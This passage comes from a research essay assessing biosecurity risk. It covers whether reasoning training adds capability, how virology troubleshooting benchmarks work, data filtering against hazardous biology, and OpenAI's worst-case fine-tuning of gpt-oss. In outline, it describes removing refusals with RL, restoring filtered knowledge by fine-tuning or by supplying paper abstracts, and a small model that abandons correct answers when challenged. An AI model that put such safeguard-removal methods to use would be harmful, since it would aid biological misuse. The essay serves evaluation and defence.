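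If the two curves cross, the base model sometimes reaches answers that it would almost never reach in one try, and RL makes a model's replies less varied. The crossing doesn't show whether the base model reasoned its way to those answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one on about 23 percent of problems. Guessing may also favour the base model, because its answers vary more. In 16 replies to a problem, Qwen3-4B-Base gave an average of 9.4 different answers, compared with 8.0 for its RL version.

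Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model for four of six. They also found the same crossing on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests, so a lucky guess is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a handful of problems is too few to show how much it contributes.

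A base model's curve also depends on how the model is prompted. Yue and colleagues used plain prompts without examples to keep the comparison fair. When Wang and colleagues added their opening to Qwen3-14B, its pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 38 to 62 percent without further training. A model that fails a problem in 16 tries may therefore solve it with a better opening. With enough tries, even random text would contain a solution, so calling a problem "within reach" is meaningful only for a stated number of tries.

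### Signs that training adds ability

Distillation affects pass@k differently from RL. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the base model at every number of tries they plotted. It solved problems that the base model failed on every try. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports a large rise in pass@k after distillation of a small Microsoft model.

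The Olmo scores support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, the base model solves 41.5 percent of the problems within 16 tries, or 44.2 percent with the "Okay" opening. Olmo Think solves 64.6 percent on a single try, though more tries would surely raise the base model's score.

The amount of data matters too. OpenThoughts kept gaining as its training set grew to 1.2 million examples, whereas a small set like s1's should be enough if fine-tuning only switched on a finished skill. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B, which no opening helped but which solved half the AIME 2024 problems after fine-tuning on 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples.

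The student may gain knowledge as much as reasoning skill. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sorted questions by how often the base model answered them correctly in 256 tries. A student that had learned new knowledge from its teacher improved even on questions the base model almost never got right. One that had learned only the teacher's style of reasoning improved mainly on questions the base model often got right, as RL models do, and got worse at the hardest questions.

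On-policy distillation is closer to RL. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to teach three smaller Qwen3 models. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and test, the student solved fewer problems in one try after training than it had in 32 or 48 tries before. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the student had never solved before. The one large exception was on AIME 2026, where the 4-billion-parameter student solved 40 percent of the problems in 48 tries before training and 70 percent after.

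The two readings are therefore compatible. Training a model on its own attempts mostly brings out abilities it already has, while large-scale copying from a better model can add to them. Outsiders may have less to add to a newer base model, because its developer has already done some of the copying in mid-training.

### Estimating the skill without training

To the extent that the skill is already in the base model, an evaluator can measure much of it in an afternoon. Lowering the temperature costs nothing, and searching for a good opening costs a few dollars. Power sampling is more expensive, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

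Where the test has an answer key, pass@k also gives a rough forecast of a model's score after training. In *Solving Without Stopping*, a student's average score after training was 50 to 87 percent of the share of problems it had solved in many tries beforehand. A small model that solves 60 percent of a set in 48 tries might reach 30 to 52 percent on one try after a similar run. This range comes from mathematics problems and small students of a single teacher, and supervised distillation from a much stronger model could produce higher scores.

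To the extent that training adds new skill, these methods will miss it, and the evaluator has to train the model to measure the gain. A high score from one of these methods is therefore far more informative than a low one. If two fixed tokens nearly double a base model's score, the model already has the ability and any user can make use of it. A model whose score doesn't change may still gain a great deal from training, as Llama-3.1-8B does.

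The choice of method also depends on the test. Many tests of hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, where allowing many tries is useless because a model can get the right answer by guessing. A good opening avoids that problem because the evaluator still counts only one try. The search for an opening needs only answers that a program can compare, but it would not work for free-form advice on a failed experiment, where two good replies may have no words in common.

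Power sampling does not need answers that can be compared with one another. On GPQA Diamond it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 27.8 percent, barely above guessing, to 38.9 percent. The same model scored 39.9 percent after RL on mathematics problems. Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's score to 35.3 percent, so here too the default sampling settings accounted for most of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained one.

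## From mathematics to the laboratory: does added reasoning bring troubleshooting skill?

The clearest science gains from added reasoning are on exams such as GPQA Diamond, where the question contains all the relevant facts and the right answer is among the options. Someone troubleshooting a failed experiment has neither all the facts nor a list of possible answers. In a harmless example from Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a textbook can explain how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, but it can't teach anyone what to do when the cells die partway through the procedure. Finding the cause takes knowledge of what tends to go wrong and reasoning about the particular case, and a reasoning stage mainly adds the second.

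### Three tests of practical knowledge

The best-known written test of laboratory troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization, built and describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. These cover virology methods that are useful for medicine but could be misused, except for a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

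ProtocolQA covers more ordinary bench work. Its questions are based on published protocols with errors introduced, and ask how to fix the failures that would result. It is part of LAB-Bench, a suite that also tests skills such as searching the literature and reading figures, according to *LifeSciBench*. Specialists scored 79 percent on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI uses an open-ended version and puts the expert baseline at 54 percent, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

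The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), also from SecureBio, is the closest of the three to the hazard. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its 100 questions concern laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the test as non-public, so a developer is less likely to have trained a model on the answers by accident.

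VCT and HPCT have an unusually strict scoring rule. A VCT question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Blind guessing therefore succeeds at most about one time in 15. The rule also magnifies differences in skill. Suppose somebody judges each of seven statements correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

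$$q^7,$$

which is 21 percent when $q$ is 0.80 and 52 percent when $q$ is 0.91. A test-taker who is moderately better at judging single statements can therefore have more than twice the score. Real judgments aren't independent, but the example shows why an expert score of around 21 percent does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology.

### Reasoning models and their predecessors

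The direct experiment would be to run VCT on a base model before and after adding a reasoning stage built on mathematics. The scores SecureBio published in 2025 allow only a rougher comparison, between older and newer models from the same company.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024 without a reasoning stage, was the first model to beat the median expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from the following year, scored 37.6 percent and beat 81 percent of the experts. Google also changed other things between the two, such as the training data and the model itself, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

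Comparing models from different companies suggests that the share may be small. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning stage, scored 33.6 percent, only four points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 322 questions, a gap of that size could be due to chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a clearer lead over Claude, at 43.8 percent, but like Gemini it differed from Claude in many other ways. The experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities.

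SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not give AI its edge over virologists, since ordinary models already had it. In its explanation, each answer represents the consensus of a few experts, and models have absorbed that consensus from papers, forums and patents. If so, VCT scores depend mainly on what a model learned in pretraining. Reasoning could still help, but the reasoning stage would matter less here than in mathematics, where it can multiply a score several times.

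Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only part of VCT more than quadrupled over that period, and the best score on ProtocolQA more than doubled. Much of this period came before the first reasoning models. The best models passed the expert baseline on VCT's text questions but not on ProtocolQA. A claim that a model troubleshoots "better than experts" should therefore name the test.

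### Open-weight scores in November 2026

Open-weight models have since overtaken the best closed models of early 2025. The company Reflection compared 13 open-weight models on VCT, HPCT and two broader SecureBio tests in its report on Beam, its first such model. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers to research problems. The table gives the scores as percentages.

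| Test | Questions | Best open-weight score | Beam | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only part | 107 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 52.0 | 21.1 |
| HPCT | 100 | 61.0 (Beam) | 61.0 | 31 |
| MBCT | 200 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 48.5 | 33 |
| WCB | 96 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 37.9 | 14 |

The expert reference scores are defined differently across the tests. On HPCT and MBCT, experts answered questions matched to their expertise, and SecureBio reports the reference score as better than the median. On WCB, the reference is a score above the average of biologists with doctorates. Small differences between models mean little on tests this short. On HPCT, the top five models are within one point of each other, and three tie for third place at 60 percent.

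Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 percent on HPCT, well above the expert reference. So a new base model would have to do very well on these tests, once any reasoning had been added, to offer more than people can already download. But Reflection ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, so the scores can't show how much the reasoning stage contributed.

### A chemistry student that could already reason

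A Stanford study from October 2026 shows more directly what reasoning traces can add in a laboratory science, though it concerns planning chemical reactions rather than repairing failed ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict a reaction's main product from its starting materials. They used about 50,000 reactions from US patents and kept 5,000 of them for testing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded molecule.

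The teacher was Kimi K3, an open-weight reasoning model. It wrote a trace for each of 40,000 training reactions. It was given the correct product each time, so it only had to explain the answer. After learning from these traces, each student trained on its own correct attempts. A final round of preference tuning favored the student's correct attempts over its incorrect ones.

| After | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) |
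|---|---|---|
| No chemistry training | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Teacher's traces | 31.0 | 79.0 |
| Its own correct traces | 38.9 | 79.3 |
| Preference tuning | 42.8 | 79.6 |

Aneesh and colleagues call the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B a base model, but it had already been through a general reasoning stage of training. It wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace, yet it predicted almost no reactions correctly. Worked examples in the prompt fixed most of its formatting errors, but its accuracy was still only 1 to 2 percent. More than half of its valid answers repeated the starting material.

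That is evidence against assuming that reasoning learned on mathematics carries over to any science. It seems to conflict with the OpenThoughts experiments, in which mathematics traces improved science exam scores as much as chemistry traces did, but the difference probably comes from the task. A multiple-choice exam question mostly requires a model to reason about textbook facts it saw in training, whereas predicting a reaction requires it to write out an exact molecular structure, using patterns that a small model may never have learned.

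The two student models learned from identical teacher traces, but the 8-billion-parameter model ended that stage at 31 percent and the larger one at 79. Aneesh and colleagues attribute the small model's ceiling to its pretraining. Results on one class of reactions, which build rings containing more than one element, support this. The small model almost never got these right, however many tries it had, while the larger model solved 42.7 percent of them after training on the same traces. Part of the larger model's overall gain came from learning to be brief. Before training, more than half of its replies hit the length limit before giving an answer, and the teacher's traces taught it to write shorter ones.

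Training on its own attempts mostly made the small model more reliable. Its accuracy on a single try rose by about 13 points over the two self-training stages, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine tries rose by only about 4. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for RL in mathematics.

The final scores also call for some caution, because many of the patent records omit the chemical that drives the reaction, so the students partly learned how this dataset records reactions. Kimi K3 scored 57.4 percent without seeing the answers, but when that chemical was missing, it often concluded that nothing would happen. The larger student therefore did not necessarily understand chemistry better than its teacher.

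When Aneesh and colleagues then told the small model that an answer was wrong, without giving a reason, it abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers, compared with only 3 to 6 percent when they asked for a neutral review. It corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong answers when challenged. The challenge lowered the model's accuracy more as training progressed, by 3.7 points after training on the teacher's traces and by 9.2 points after the last stage.

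This weakness matters for troubleshooting, which usually begins when somebody reports that something did not work. Good advice can fail because the person carried it out badly, and a model that abandons the advice at the first complaint would misdirect them. Unlike these challenges, though, a real report of failure contains evidence. Aneesh and colleagues also tested only the smaller student this way, so the larger one may hold to its answers more firmly.

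### How domain training can remove reasoning

The small model learned chemistry from its teacher, but the training also weakened its general habit of reconsidering its reasoning. After fine-tuning, only 13 percent of its traces contained any reconsidering, close to the teacher's 11 percent. Asking it to think for longer produced longer replies but did not improve accuracy.

The loss can be much greater when the training data contains no reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions with ordinary explained answers. Every 100 updates, they measured the models' accuracy and how often a reply contained a complete reasoning trace.

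For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry replies with a complete trace fell to zero, while accuracy on chemistry rose to between 50 and 57 percent. The training would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at the answers. The damage spread to other subjects. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reasoned in only 60 percent of its replies and solved 80 percent of the problems. When it did reason, it was right 98 percent of the time, so it could still reason well.

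Small choices in the training format had large effects. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept complete reasoning traces in 71 percent of its chemistry replies when the training data contained an empty space where the reasoning should go, and in none when the data omitted that space. Excluding the empty space from the loss, so that the model wasn't trained to leave it empty, preserved much of the reasoning. Adding traces from a teacher also did so in most cases. With Olmo-3-7B, however, teacher traces worked worst of all, and only 22 percent of its replies to the mathematics problems still contained a complete trace.

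An outsider who wants both domain knowledge and reasoning can therefore lose one while adding the other. An evaluator can make the same mistake. If a laboratory fine-tunes a reasoning model on biology texts to find its worst-case capability, the model may gain knowledge but lose reasoning skill, and its score will then understate what a more careful outsider could achieve. The laboratory can easily guard against this by checking whether the model still produces complete reasoning traces. Twist and colleagues worked with small models and one main dataset, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

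### When knowledge is the limit

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, applied most of the s1 method to medical questions, which allows a comparison with mathematics. They started from 196,000 questions, mostly from medical exams, removed the easy ones as the s1 team had, and had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for the rest. They kept about 23,000 traces with correct answers and selected 1,000 of them for a small set. The table gives average scores over ten medical test sets.

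| Model | No added traces (%) | 1,000 traces (%) | 23,000 traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.7 | 68.2 | not tested |

Muennighoff and colleagues used the same 32-billion-parameter model for s1. Training it on a thousand mostly mathematical traces had removed over half of its errors on MATH-500, whereas training it on a thousand medical traces removed about a fifth of its errors in medicine. The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the medical gain is close to what s1 achieved on GPQA. Reasoning traces help less where the questions depend on facts, even when the traces come from the right field.

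Size made as much difference as training. With 23,000 traces, the small model only reached the level the larger one had before training. Larger models generally store more facts, and when Huang and colleagues read through failures, they found that missing knowledge was the cause. In one example, the small model trained on 1,000 traces lacked the fact of which larger artery supplies a certain artery in the head. It wrote the longest reasoning of the three trained models and still got the answer wrong. The other two had stored the fact and answered after fairly little reasoning.

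More reasoning did not make up for gaps in the models' knowledge. Gains levelled off at about 4,000 tokens, and forcing the models to continue by adding "Wait" brought almost no improvement. It sometimes did harm, as when a model had the right answer about a kidney defect, reconsidered, recalled something false and changed its answer. A model can often find a mistake in mathematics by redoing the calculation, but it has no such check on a fact it remembers wrongly.

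These are still exam questions, and a few selected failures can't show how often missing knowledge causes errors. The traces also contain medical facts, so the larger training set probably taught the model some medicine as well as reasoning.

### Removing knowledge before release

A developer can also test how much knowledge matters by keeping it out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of these models, they left out all text that a filter had linked to biological threats.

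The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection and 9 percent of the mid-training collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation for training.

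O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest option, so they dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

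The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. This took about 10,000 updates, some 30 times as many as s1 needed to learn to reason. The models withstood it, whereas outsiders typically need no more than a few hundred updates to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. A reasoning stage built on mathematics would probably not restore it, though O'Brien and colleagues did not train on reasoning traces.

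Ten thousand updates is not a high barrier in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at the price NovaSky paid. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 updates can run several thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be the shortage of good training text, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That shortage may protect less than it seems to, since *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training open-weight models on harmless outputs from a frontier model can raise their ability in hazardous chemistry.

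Outsiders can also get round the filter without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful subjects, blocked this method. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

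An evaluator should therefore test a filtered model both with and without documents or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can find the right paper can also read it themselves, which limits what the model adds. The model could add more when the answer has to be pieced together from many papers. A reasoning stage would be most useful in those cases, but each test question needed only one abstract.

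It is uncertain how far the result extends to current models. The models tested were small, far less capable than others of their time, and had no instruction training. The tests measured recall of facts, and a larger model might infer some of the facts a filter had removed. Developers have nonetheless adopted data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. Reflection screened Beam's data for personal details and sexual content but left filters for specific hazards to later models.

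Outsiders also have fewer resources for adding practical knowledge to a model than for adding mathematics. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reasoning models in 28 disciplines and found mathematics and computer science among the best supplied with datasets, methods and tests. Fields that depend on laboratory or field work had far less. The life sciences as a whole scored only slightly below the physical sciences for public training resources, at 1.89 against 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 3. But that average includes subjects such as genetics, where much of the work is done on computers.

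### From a written answer to a working experiment

Reflection's VCT scores cover only the 107 text-only questions. The other 172 in the current version need an image, and people at a bench often start from something they see, such as a cloudy dish or a faint band on a gel. An expert who knew which details mattered also wrote the description in every question, whereas a beginner may leave out the detail that explains the failure.

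Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tasks outperformed experts. Novices did poorly in a longer task, in which Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero, although both models had scored far above the expert reference on HPCT. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and most of that difference came from one participant who scored 56. The trial was very small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helped.

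Hands-on work involves difficulties that planning can't remove. In a randomized trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with internet access alone. They estimated that the models raised success by a factor of 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or none. Today's models are much stronger, but they still can't do the physical work.

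Access to materials is a separate barrier. Researchers normally need years of training before an institution gives them access to dangerous pathogens, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that this has kept the number of people able to misuse such knowledge small. A better model does not provide that access, although it may help somebody look for another way to get it.

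Written tests also leave out the wait for results. A model answers a VCT question in minutes and an evaluator marks it at once. In a laboratory, cells have to grow before anyone can tell whether the advice worked, and a beginner whose second attempt also fails may not know whether to blame the advice or their own technique.

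## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a developer does the outsider's training before release

In August 2025, OpenAI relied heavily on written troubleshooting tests to decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with 117 billion parameters that runs on a single large graphics processor. Before the release, OpenAI researchers acted as a hostile outsider might, training the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and computer intrusion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

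Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Malicious fine-tuning tries to measure worst-case capability directly by changing the model as an attacker would and testing the result.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what OpenAI calls High capability in biology or cybersecurity. A model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The second question, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both and released the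 model.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good software and hardware for RL, and can collect training data in the hazardous field, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Even $1 million is about 90 times what it would cost to train a 32-billion-parameter student on a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, and about 50,000 times the cost of the s1 run.

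The assumed budget supports this last restriction less than it seems to. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At the $2.96 an hour that NovaSky paid, that would cost $6.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for the processor time in the final run, but would still need the data, the expertise and the money for trial runs beforehand. At the bottom of the range, $1 million buys about a sixth of the hours. The restriction was reasonable in 2025, but it depends more on the attacker's knowledge than on the budget.

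To simulate an attacker, OpenAI also used the RL software it uses to train its own reasoning models, an advantage that real outsiders lack. It did not publish what the exercise cost.

### Removing refusals, then adding skill

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by adding a short stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

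Some of the scores would have been meaningless without this step. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the expert reference of 20 percent.

The second aim was to make the model more capable in one field at a time. For biology, the researchers used RL on biology questions, with a web browser available, and included practice in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used RL on hacking contests. They published only an outline of the method and kept the resulting models private.

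Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from the browser. An outsider could probably get much of that cheaply, because people routinely remove refusals from open-weight models and OpenAI had already trained the released gpt-oss to use a browser. The more expensive parts may have added little, although RL did give the model more practice at searching.

### Against other models and against experts

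Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse biology requests. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and Qwen3 Thinking (from Alibaba). The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Expert reference | Against the reference | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
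|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 20% | above | below | about level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | below | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The one-point lead over o3 on the tacit knowledge test, which covers what people usually learn only by working in a field, is too small to mean anything. Wallace and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before the release. The model card reports on the release version, and o3 is ahead on that test there too.

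SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. On average across its four tests, including VCT and HPCT, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. In longer tasks and manual questioning, SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower.

The fine-tuned model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On ProtocolQA, no model in the comparison reached the median expert's score of 42 percent, and OpenAI's reference score was higher still, at 54 percent. The researchers had noticed this weakness early and aimed part of the training at it. They also asked several copies of the model the same question and took the most common answer. They report the results of this method only for the tacit knowledge test, where it did not help.

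### TroubleshootingBench

ProtocolQA's questions come from published protocols, so a model can do well by remembering the originals. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly.

For each procedure, the scientist invented three ways of carrying out a step badly and described the result of each. The person being tested sees the procedure and the bad result, then writes a short answer saying what went wrong. The mistake might be poor technique in homogenizing tissue, a skill people tend to learn in the lab. After review, OpenAI kept 52 procedures, with 156 questions.

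Twelve other experts then answered one question per procedure. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as the reference, which is roughly the third-best of the twelve scores. Each of the 52 questions is worth almost two percentage points. Even good experts missed most of the questions, probably in part because different mistakes can spoil an experiment in the same way.

All the models scored below the reference on TroubleshootingBench in August 2025, but gpt-oss did significantly better than the three other open-weight models, even before the malicious fine-tuning. Of all the results, this one fits worst with OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance open-weight models in biology. TroubleshootingBench is only one of four tests, and a small one. But it is the closest to real lab work and the least likely to reward a model for remembering a published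 answer, so an evaluator could reasonably give it more weight than the others.

### Little change in cybersecurity

In the hacking contests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and kept the professional ones for the test. The trained model came within 3 percentage points of o3 when allowed 12 tries at each challenge. Its gain over gpt-oss without this extra training was small enough that it could be due to chance.

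OpenAI also ran five exercises in which a model had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, but the model card reports none.

Removing refusals and letting the model browse had helped most in biology, but could do little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It did not try to use its browser in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with computer security.

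An attacker who can retry freely may not need a high success rate. To estimate how far retrying could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's scores:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one try and $\alpha$ allows for tries that tend to fail in the same way. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent tries. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, then 16 tries are worth only 4 independent ones. With a 20 percent chance per try, 16 tries would succeed 59 percent of the time instead of 97.

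They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public source code for weaknesses on their own machine, but it would be much harder on a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention.

### Half the biology, the same scores

OpenAI had already tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cutting several collections of biology-related text to about half their size. To check whether the cut had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on GPQA and AIME but had been trained without such a cut. They removed o4-mini's refusals as well and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on the biology tests, but it didn't.

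In the Deep Ignorance experiments, by contrast, filtering left small models doing no better than guessing on a test of hazardous biology. Halving the material on a subject is different from removing it, though. If a fact appears in forty documents, about twenty remain after halving, and that may well be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison with o4-mini is also loose, because the two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect.

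Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology but less convincing for the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training on those documents might raise the model's capability further.

### A model that could already reason

OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through a long reasoning stage, using RL methods similar to those used for o3, on problems in mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected only targeted improvements from more RL. The small gains they measured are what an attacker could add after that stage. They don't show that fine-tuning a base model would achieve little, because there the attacker would still have the whole reasoning stage to add.

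In a side experiment, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts at hacking challenges by a forerunner of o3, and its scores did not improve. DeepSeek used the same general method on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, which then solved half the problems on AIME 2024. The subjects and amounts of data were different, but a likely reason gpt-oss did not improve is that it had already learned most of what such examples teach.

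The gpt-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort, and comparing their scores at each setting gives a rough idea of how much long reasoning contributes.

| Test | Low effort (%) | High effort (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 92.5 | 85% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 80.1 | 40% |
| MMLU | 85.9 | 90.0 | 29% |

As in the earlier experiments, longer reasoning helps most in mathematics and least where the answer depends on knowing facts. Even at low effort, the model benefits from what it learned in the reasoning stage, so these figures probably understate what that stage added. Because OpenAI ran the malicious fine-tuning and the tests that followed at high effort, the results can't show how much reasoning contributed to troubleshooting.

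gpt-oss-120b also knows relatively few facts for a model that reasons so well. Without a browser it answered 16.8 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly, compared with 24.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning stage. Wallace and colleagues concede that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that more pretraining might therefore achieve what RL did not. A base model that knows a great deal of biology but has never learned to reason at length is nearly the opposite case. The experiments on gpt-oss are a poor guide to how far such a model could rise.

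### Rivals without the same training

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. They used special prompts to avoid refusals, but otherwise tested these models largely as anyone could download them, mostly without a browser. Comparing a worst-case fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rivals that had not been fine-tuned this way understates what an attacker could already do with those rivals. Kimi K2 may have had the most room to improve, since it was then an instruct model without long reasoning. Moonshot AI released a reasoning version later in 2025.

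This error makes the decision about gpt-oss more cautious, because an unmodified rival that matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss would probably match or beat it if it were fine-tuned too. Wallace and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the released gpt-oss without a browser, and another open-weight model scored about as well on most tests. But the exercise gives too low an estimate of how dangerous open-weight models in general had become, because it didn't measure the worst case for the other three.

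The assessment of marginal risk also depended on timing, since gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. When OpenAI began, its main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI then cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability even if no single model is much better than the last. If ten successive models each add three points to a test score, the total gain is thirty points, yet every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. The researchers therefore recommend considering the absolute level of capability as well as marginal risk.

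### Why o3 is no longer a useful ceiling

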